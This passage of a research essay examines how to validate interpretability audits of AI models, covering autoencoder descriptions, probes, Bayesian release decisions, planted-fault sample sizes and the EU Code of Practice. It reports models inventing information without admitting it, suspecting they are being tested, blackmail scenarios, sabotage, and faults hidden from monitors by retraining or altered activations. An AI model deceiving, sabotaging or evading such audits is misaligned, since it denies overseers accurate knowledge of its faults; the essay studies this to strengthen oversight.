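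Another test used office tasks that were impossible because some information was missing. Qwen sometimes invented the information without admitting it. The autoencoder's descriptions of these passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The detection procedure raised false alarms on about 1% of honest transcripts. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing would not use it to compare versions of the autoencoder.

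They also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the hint to check whether it had caused the error. Several improvements to the autoencoder raised its scores on most tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite the CHIVE result in support. Together, the two studies suggest that current tools are better at finding what a model represents than why it acted.

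### Reconstruction as a substitute for accuracy

Anthropic trains natural-language autoencoders on reconstruction because it can't check directly whether a description is right. Reconstruction is a questionable criterion because a text could identify an activation without describing it, as a barcode identifies a product. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an early system of this type, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

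Bazzani and Mossing found that the autoencoders' ability to reveal a book's period, or the method behind a mathematical answer, improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. When they penalised false statements throughout training, errors fell mainly because the descriptions became vague. Applying the penalty only for a short period at the end worked better. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed the objective so that a description has to fit the whole range of activations compatible with it. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of invented detail.

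These corrections all depend on statements that can be checked, and most of those are about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, but they note that their analysis doesn't cover statements about the model's thinking. An autoencoder could therefore become very accurate about the text while remaining unreliable about the model's suspicions.

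### When no outside label exists

Researchers could find the right answer for Gemma's coding error by running the model again, and for a planted secret they have a record of what they trained. They have no equivalent way to check whether an ordinary model has an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The source of a prompt shows only whether its author meant it as a test. The model's written reasoning, by definition, does not mention an unspoken suspicion, and the model may lie if an auditor asks about it directly.

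Researchers can partly check the autoencoder's readings when a model says it suspects a test. In the evaluation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model voiced this suspicion more often than the readings showed it. Most of the 50 sampled tokens were far from the sentence voicing the suspicion, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to it did not mention a test either. No one can measure whether the autoencoder is better or worse at detecting a suspicion the model does not voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model suspects a test.

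Without a label, an auditor has to return to Cronbach and Meehl's method and look for cases where the rival interpretations predict different results. The two coding sessions that the autoencoder flagged suggest such a case, since both were conversations about designing evaluations. An auditor could collect many conversations in which a model helps to test another system. These should score low if the instrument measures the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated itself, and high if the instrument responds to evaluation as a topic.

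The auditor could also rerun transcripts, as CHIVE does. She would remove the test-like cues from the prompts of flagged transcripts and similar unflagged ones, then count how often the model's behaviour changed in each set. If the instrument detects a suspicion of being tested that affects behaviour, the behaviour should change more often in the flagged set. This experiment can't reveal suspicions that don't affect behaviour, but it would give her a measured outcome for those that could make a safety test misleading.

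## Turning validation results into a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is that this model has a fault, given what the audit found. Validation studies measure how often the audit flags models that researchers already know to be faulty or sound. The developer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a fault from these rates, but also needs an estimate of how common the fault is among comparable models.

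### What an audit result is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like this one have a serious fault, and that the audit catches half of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The audit flags 25 faulty models and 95 sound ones, and it clears the other 25 faulty models and 855 sound ones. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model is faulty from 5% to 25/880, or about 2.8%, and a flag raises it to 25/120, or about 21%.

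In general, if p is the starting probability, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

probability of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

probability of a fault after a flag = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

If the audit catches only 22% of the 50 faulty models, it clears the other 39. A model that passes then has a 39/894, or about 4.4%, chance of being faulty, which is only slightly below the 5% chance before the audit.

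Nobody has a record of how often advanced models have hidden faults, so the 5% is the least certain of these numbers. A developer should therefore show the result for a range of starting probabilities. With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, the probabilities are:

| Starting probability | Clean result, 50% sensitivity | Clean result, 22% sensitivity | Flag, 50% sensitivity | Flag, 22% sensitivity |
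|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 35.5% |

Two people who accept the same audit can still disagree about whether to release the model because, before the audit, one put the probability that it had the problem at 1% and the other at 20%. More data about the audit won't settle that disagreement.

Whether 2.8% is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing a faulty model does R times as much harm as holding back a sound one, the developer should release only when the probability of a fault is below 1/(R + 1). With R at 30, the limit is 3.2%, so the developer can release after a clean result from the better audit but not from the weaker one. With R at 100, the limit is about 1%, and an audit would need a sensitivity of about 83% for a clean result to justify release,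 which neither audit has. With R at 10, the limit is 9.1%, so the developer would have released the model without an audit, and only a flag could change that decision. Citing a clean result as the reason for release would then be misleading.

### Success rates that do not fit the formula

The 22% in the example is close to the 22.2% average success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues report across tools on the hardest group of AuditBench models. But their rate can't go into the formula, because it counts a run as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, and in a real audit nobody knows which guess that is. If making ten guesses counted as a flag, the audit would flag every model, faulty or sound, and the probability would stay at 5%.

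A developer could reach a verdict by testing each of the ten guesses. Suppose the right fault is among the guesses for half of the faulty models, and the test confirms a real fault 90% of the time. The procedure then identifies the right fault in 45% of faulty models. If the test also confirms 2% of wrong guesses, and these errors are independent, a sound model has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of at least one false confirmation.

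An AUC can't be used in the formula either, because it averages over every possible threshold. The developer needs the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use.

### How many planted faults are enough

If an audit misses 5% of faults, the chance that it finds 59 out of 59 independent planted faults is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. A developer whose audit finds all 59 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. For a miss rate below m, the number needed is

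n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m), rounded up

With no misses, supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 20% takes 14 faults, below 10% takes 29, below 5% takes 59 and below 1% takes 299. A single miss raises the number for the 5% claim to 93. The same numbers apply to false alarm rates, with sound models in place of faulty ones.

Existing studies are much smaller. The researcher in Anthropic's sabotage experiment identified all three saboteurs, but three successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. The saboteurs also misbehaved mainly when Anthropic's own staff used them, so the experiment covers a narrow kind of fault. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. If those ten are treated as a random sample, the agent's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. For a model with a 5% starting probability of having a fault, and a 10% false-alarm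 rate, a clean result could then reduce that probability to anywhere between 0.4% and 3.7%.

The planted faults also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours. An audit that found the fault in all 56 would seem to have a miss rate below 5.2%. If an audit that finds one version of a behaviour always finds the other three, however, there are really 14 tests, and the miss rate could be as high as 19%. Results for related models will usually fall between these extremes. A common approximation is

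effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of versions of each behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22, and the limit on the miss rate is about 12.5%. Running the agent 16 times on each model shows how consistent it is, but doesn't add any faults.

Even results from 59 independent planted faults support claims only about similar faults. The confidence interval does not account for the possibility that natural faults are harder to find.

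### What a second tool adds

Suppose a developer runs two tools and counts a model as flagged if either tool flags it. Each tool catches half of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, together they catch 75% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 19% of the sound ones, and two clean results lower the probability that a model is faulty from 5% to 1.6%. But if the tools miss exactly the same faulty models and only their false alarms are independent, together they still catch only 50%. The probability of a fault after two clean results is then 3.1%, slightly higher than the 2.8% after a clean result from one tool alone, because the second tool adds only false alarms.

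To find out whether two tools share blind spots, the developer can run both on the same models with planted faults and count how many faults both tools found, only one found, and neither found.

In psychology, a test's incremental validity is how much it improves prediction when added to existing evidence. For an interpretability tool, the existing evidence should include the best black-box testing the developer can run. Suppose black-box testing finds 36 of 60 planted faults and a white-box tool finds 30, including 27 that black-box testing also found. The tool finds 50% of the faults on its own, but adding it to black-box testing raises detection only from 60% to 65%. It has found 3 of the 24 faults that black-box testing missed, and with so few cases, its true detection rate on such faults could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

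Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, warn that a test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Similarly, a model that reaches an interpretability audit has usually passed behavioural tests, so any faults it still has are ones those tests missed. For release, the relevant measure is the tool's sensitivity to these remaining faults.

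A probe's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with other ways of detecting harmful requests and unsafe replies. The probes' AUC was about 0.40 higher than that of a simple program that looked for 16 patterns of refusal wording. Compared with the best safety judge for each task (a language model that classifies text), the probes' AUC was 0.018 higher for recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower for predicting unsafe behaviour. These small differences are exploratory because the researchers picked the best judges and probes after seeing the results. In another test, the probes appeared to beat their comparator by 0.20, but the length of the reply alone gave an AUC of 0.995 for Llama. Only one of the four model families had a probe that beat length, by 2.5 points.

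A later experiment by the same team had more favourable results. Its new probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the team tested them on requests absent from the training data, whereas in the earlier experiments the same request could appear in both sets. For Llama, the probe predicted whether the reply would be unsafe with an AUC of 0.983. Its AUC was 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it detected more than whether the request was harmful. The labels came from judge models that had read the replies. An auditor who can read the replies can use those judges directly, so the probe's advantage is that it gives a warning earlier and with less computation.

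These comparisons set one score against another, so they don't show how much the probe's score would add to the judge's. A probe with a lower AUC than the judge could still help if it detected cases the judge missed.

### When the evidence expires

Validation evidence applies to a particular instrument, model and training process, all of which developers change often. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, addresses such changes for safety assessments in general. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. They must update the justification if they have reason to think something has materially undermined it, such as further training, access to new tools, a serious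 incident or a discovery that casts doubt on the evaluations. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. The most capable models generally need an updated report at least every six months.

An auditor could apply the same idea to an interpretability instrument:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A little more training of the same model | Reliability and null checks, and detection of some of the planted faults in the new version |
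| A new model | Both error rates, after rebuilding the instrument for that model |
| A new training method | Detection of faults planted by that method |
| Better black-box testing | The measurement of what the instrument adds |
| Training that rewards a low score on the instrument | Everything, with a second instrument that the training did not target |

The last change is the most damaging because it can remove the signal without removing the fault. This can happen even if training doesn't use the score directly, because a developer that retrains every flagged model until it passes is selecting for low scores. In the original example, the audit flagged 25 faulty models and 95 sound ones. Suppose retraining removes the fault from 10 of the 25 and hides it from the instrument in the other 15, so that all 120 models pass a second audit. All 1,000 models now have clean results, and 40 of them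 are faulty. Retraining has reduced the number of faulty models from 50 to 40, but the probability that a model with a clean result is faulty has risen from 2.8% to 4%.

Some probes are easy to fool by deliberately changing the activations. Li and colleagues made limited, targeted changes to activations and reversed the probes' rankings in all ten configurations they tested. Ordinary training might not produce such changes, but a developer can't assume a probe would keep working under optimization pressure.

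The Code asks developers to describe the limitations of their safety measures, and one of its examples is training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes, as a separate claim in its argument, that there is no significant risk from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. This gives critics a specific claim to test. The report argues separately that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment.

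### The consequences of using a result

In Messick's view, validity covers what people do with a score. Of the 120 models that the first audit flagged, 95 were sound. Staff who see almost four false alarms for every real fault may start to dismiss flags. If they dismiss 40% of the correct ones, the procedure's sensitivity falls from 50% to 30%, even though the instrument hasn't changed. A developer might also cut back on other tests because the audit looks thorough. A trial of the instrument alone would miss both effects, so the developer also needs to study the decisions people make with its results.

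Whether a bad outcome counts against an interpretability method depends on what caused the outcome. If a developer delays a sound model because a probe mistakes role-play for deception, the delay is evidence against using that probe to measure deception. A delay that follows a correct finding may be just as expensive, but it doesn't count against the probe.

Changing how people use a score can also require new evidence. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies Messick's principle to tests of language models and treats a new base rate or decision rule as a new use. For example, if researchers validated the audit on a set in which half of the models were faulty, the original error rates would make 83% of its flags correct. If only 5% of models were faulty, 21% of its flags would be correct. A developer that quoted the 83% when deciding about release would be misusing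 it, even though it was accurate for the validation set.

### Standards to borrow

Medicine has the most directly useful standards because doctors also use imperfect tests to decide who has a condition. STARD lists 30 items that a study of a medical test should report, including how researchers recruited participants, whether they chose the cut-off in advance, and whether the people reading the test knew the right answer. The study should also report its sample size calculation, its unclear results and a table of test results against true conditions. Another item is the test's intended use and role. A test can sort patients for further examination, replace an older test or add to it, just as a probe can select transcripts for reading or supplement a behavioural audit.

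Reviewers can use QUADAS-C to appraise studies that compare tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that reviewers check whether researchers gave every patient both tests or assigned the tests at random, and whether the readers of one test were blind to the results of the other. QUADAS-C also covers comparisons of readers with and without assistance. A study of uplift has this same design, with auditors as the readers. If the same auditor examines a model first without an interpretability tool and then with it, she may do better the second time because she already knows the model.

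*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items, including ones on datasets and algorithmic bias. It covers AI systems that diagnose patients, so auditors would have to adapt it for tools used to audit AI models.

The EU's Code is more directly relevant but gives fewer numerical requirements. It requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer can show internal validity by using large enough samples, controlling for confounding and repeating tests under different conditions, and external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough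 for most evaluations. It also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment. The Code sets no minimum sensitivity, but a developer could provide this margin by calculating the probability of a fault from the lowest sensitivity compatible with the validation data.

Construct validity isn't one of the Code's three requirements, though a developer could hardly show that a probe measures deception without it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, names construct validity and discusses stand-in measures for traits such as honesty. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. The Act's duties still bind developers that choose not to follow the Code. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's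 powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Other guidance on testing AI models covers part of the problem. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the same three qualities as the Code, from the design of a test to its documentation. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations of models' responses, so it would help more with the black-box comparison than with the interpretability tool.

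Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require AI developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of such a case. Examples include assuming that the developer has considered all the important threats, and that success on a proxy task is evidence about performance on the real one. The paper argues that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* suggests testing safety cases on model organisms, which are models with a planted fault. If a developer's argument for release would also clear such a model, the argument needs to be stronger.

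These standards do not guarantee complete reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Validation work can also mislead. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own validity audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, and no result passed all the checks needed to count as confirmatory. They warn that an audit's conclusion may result from implementation details that readers can't see. Developers should therefore give reviewers the code and individual results as well as the completed checklist.

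### A minimum evidence file

Whatever the use, the file should state the exact claim, the versions of the model and instrument, the full procedure and the threshold chosen in advance. It should include the reliability and null checks, every planned test that failed, and the changes that would make the evidence expire. Mukundan and colleagues would also have it name someone with the authority to suspend use of the instrument. Each of the four uses then needs its own evidence:

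| Use | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | The share of leads that prove real, compared with reading the same number of transcripts chosen at random or by a black-box monitor. The file should say that a lack of leads is not evidence of safety. |
| Confirming a suspected fault | The false-alarm rate on sound cases that resemble the fault, with its confidence interval. Tests against the main rival explanations, such as role-play or obedience. For a causal claim, an intervention or a changed prompt that alters the behaviour as predicted. |
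| Searching for unknown faults | The detection rate of the whole procedure, with auditors who don't know the faults, separately for each behaviour and training method. False accusations against sound models. The number of faults found that the best black-box testing missed, and a list of the kinds of fault nobody tested. |
| Certifying that a fault is absent | Everything required for a search, using faults of the kind the certificate covers. Enough independent cases for the claimed miss rate, which means 59 without a miss for a rate below 5%. Evidence from natural behaviour, and evidence that training did not target the instrument. The probability of a fault after a clean result, for a range of starting probabilities, and the highest probability at which the developer would release the model. |
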